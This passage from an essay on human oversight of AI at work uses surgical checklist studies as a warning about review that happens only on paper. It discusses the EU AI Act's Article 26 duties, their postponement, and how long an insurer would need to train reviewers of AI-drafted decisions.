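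According to Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity*, 36 percent of managers in the United States used AI frequently in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 26 percent of staff without management duties. But most managers did not use it frequently, and those who do may not be better at spotting its errors.

In the call-centre experiment, short meetings with a worksheet got sales agents to share techniques they had been too embarrassed to ask about, which gives some reason for optimism. An insurer could try the same with errors by having pairs of handlers meet each week to compare the mistakes they had caught, while other handlers worked as usual. It could then plant twenty known mistakes among several hundred drafts, count how many each group found, and stop any missed ones before they reached a customer.

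### What happened to the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is a well-studied example of a safety practice whose formal adoption spread quickly. The surgical team goes through its 19 items aloud in stages, before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. They check, for instance, who the patient is, which operation they are doing and whether anyone has left a sponge inside.

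Haynes and colleagues tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals around the world (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, 2009). Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and major complications from 11 to 7 percent. Local leaders introduced the checklist to each hospital's teams, and the share of patients who received all six basic safety steps that researchers tracked rose from 34 to 57 percent.

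In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist, and they soon reported using it in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed.

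One explanation is that many teams ticked the boxes without carrying out the items. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, thought this likely. *Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy and colleagues, 2012) had already documented it at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that teams had completed the checklist before the first cut in all 142 operations. Observers in the room found that teams had carried out only about four of the 13 items on average, and that no team had done them all.

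But the original study may also have overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching. In its four hospitals in richer countries, one of them in Toronto, the fall in deaths was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Ontario's figures are compatible with a fall in deaths of up to about 20 percent, which would be worthwhile. They are therefore good evidence that near-perfect reported use can come with little measurable benefit, but not that checklists do nothing.

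Hospitals in South Carolina did better with more support. Fourteen completed a voluntary programme that helped teams adapt the checklist and practise with it. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.4 to 2.8 percent between 2010 and 2013, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly. Hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it may have been improving anyway, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's.

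An insurer that requires a signature on every AI-drafted refusal could end up like Ontario, with records that show complete review while nobody knows how many wrong refusals the reviewers caught. Surveys that ask firms whether people check AI's work have the same weakness.

### When the legal duties begin

The European Union's AI Act is the main law that requires organisations to oversee the AI they use. Its strictest duties for these organisations cover "high-risk" systems, which, according to the National Law Review, include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

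European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what an organisation using a high-risk system has to do:

- Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.
- Monitor the system, stop using it if it may pose a serious risk, and report serious incidents.
- Keep its automatic logs for at least six months.
- Tell workers and their representatives before using it on them at work.
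- Tell people when it makes, or helps to make, decisions about them.

These duties cover most parts of oversight, including some that people have to learn. But six months of logs may not be enough for a mistake that surfaces only when somebody complains a year later.

The duties were due to start in August 2026. A week before, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the new dates alongside the share of American firms that the forecast's logistic curve predicts will be using AI at each date. Adoption in Europe may differ, so the shares are only a rough guide.

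| Date | Duties for organisations using AI | US firms using AI on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Original start for most high-risk systems | 23% |
| 2 December 2027 | New start for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 37% |
| 2 August 2028 | New start for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 45% |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 69% |

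Some deadlines were postponed, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that organisations publishing deepfakes got no extra time to meet their transparency duties.

The regulation also weakened an existing duty. Since February 2025, organisations had had to ensure that staff using AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Lawmakers wanted to spare small firms a burden, but an organisation could now meet the duty by running a course, even if staff learned nothing from it. That would be adoption on paper, as may have happened in Ontario's hospitals.

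Older systems get an exemption that could outlast the delay. A high-risk system first sold before the new start date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are other copies of the same model. An employer could buy a recruitment tool in 2029 that first went on sale in 2027 and have none of the duties in Article 26. Suppliers update AI so often that many systems may lose this exemption, depending on how regulators and courts interpret "significant".

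Much ordinary office work will never be high-risk under the Act. Its list of high-risk uses includes software that sets prices for life and health insurance, but not an assistant that drafts letters about damaged cars. Since 2018, European data protection law has restricted important decisions made by software alone, so an insurer could not freely let an AI agent refuse claims. That law does much less to stop a claims handler from signing whatever the assistant writes.

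### When would two more years help?

Slower adoption helps an employer prepare only if the preparation does not start later too. Suppose an insurer plans to let a new AI agent set prices for health cover, and needs two years to train reviewers and test how many bad prices they catch. Without delay, the agent would set half of all prices by December 2028. If slow learning between colleagues delays it by two years, it would reach that level in December 2030.

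The table shows how long the agent would be setting at least half the prices before the reviewers were ready.

| When the insurer starts preparing | Without the delay | With a two-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | No time | No time |
| December 2027, when the legal duties begin | 1 year | No time |
| When the agent sets half the prices | 2 years | 2 years |
| December 2027, but slow learning also doubles the reviewers' training time | 1 year | 1 year |

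An insurer that starts preparing in December 2026 is ready in time even without the delay. If it starts when the law requires, the delay gives it a full year of protection. If it waits until the agent is setting half the prices, it gains nothing from the delay, because its preparations also start two years later.

The last row poses the biggest problem for the argument from slow learning. If reviewers learn from experienced colleagues, whatever slows the spread of the tools can also slow the training of reviewers. Reviewers are ready in December 2029 if they need two years, and in December 2031 if the delay means they need four. In both cases they are a year late. To avoid this, employers would have to teach checking faster than they teach use of the tools, perhaps by paying experienced staff to teach it.

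Lawmakers can also use up the extra time. If the duties had begun in August 2026 as planned, an insurer that waited for them would have been ready by August 2028. That is four months before the agent would have been setting half the prices, even if slow learning had not delayed its spread. The European Union's move to December 2027 used up 16 of the 24 months that slow learning might provide.
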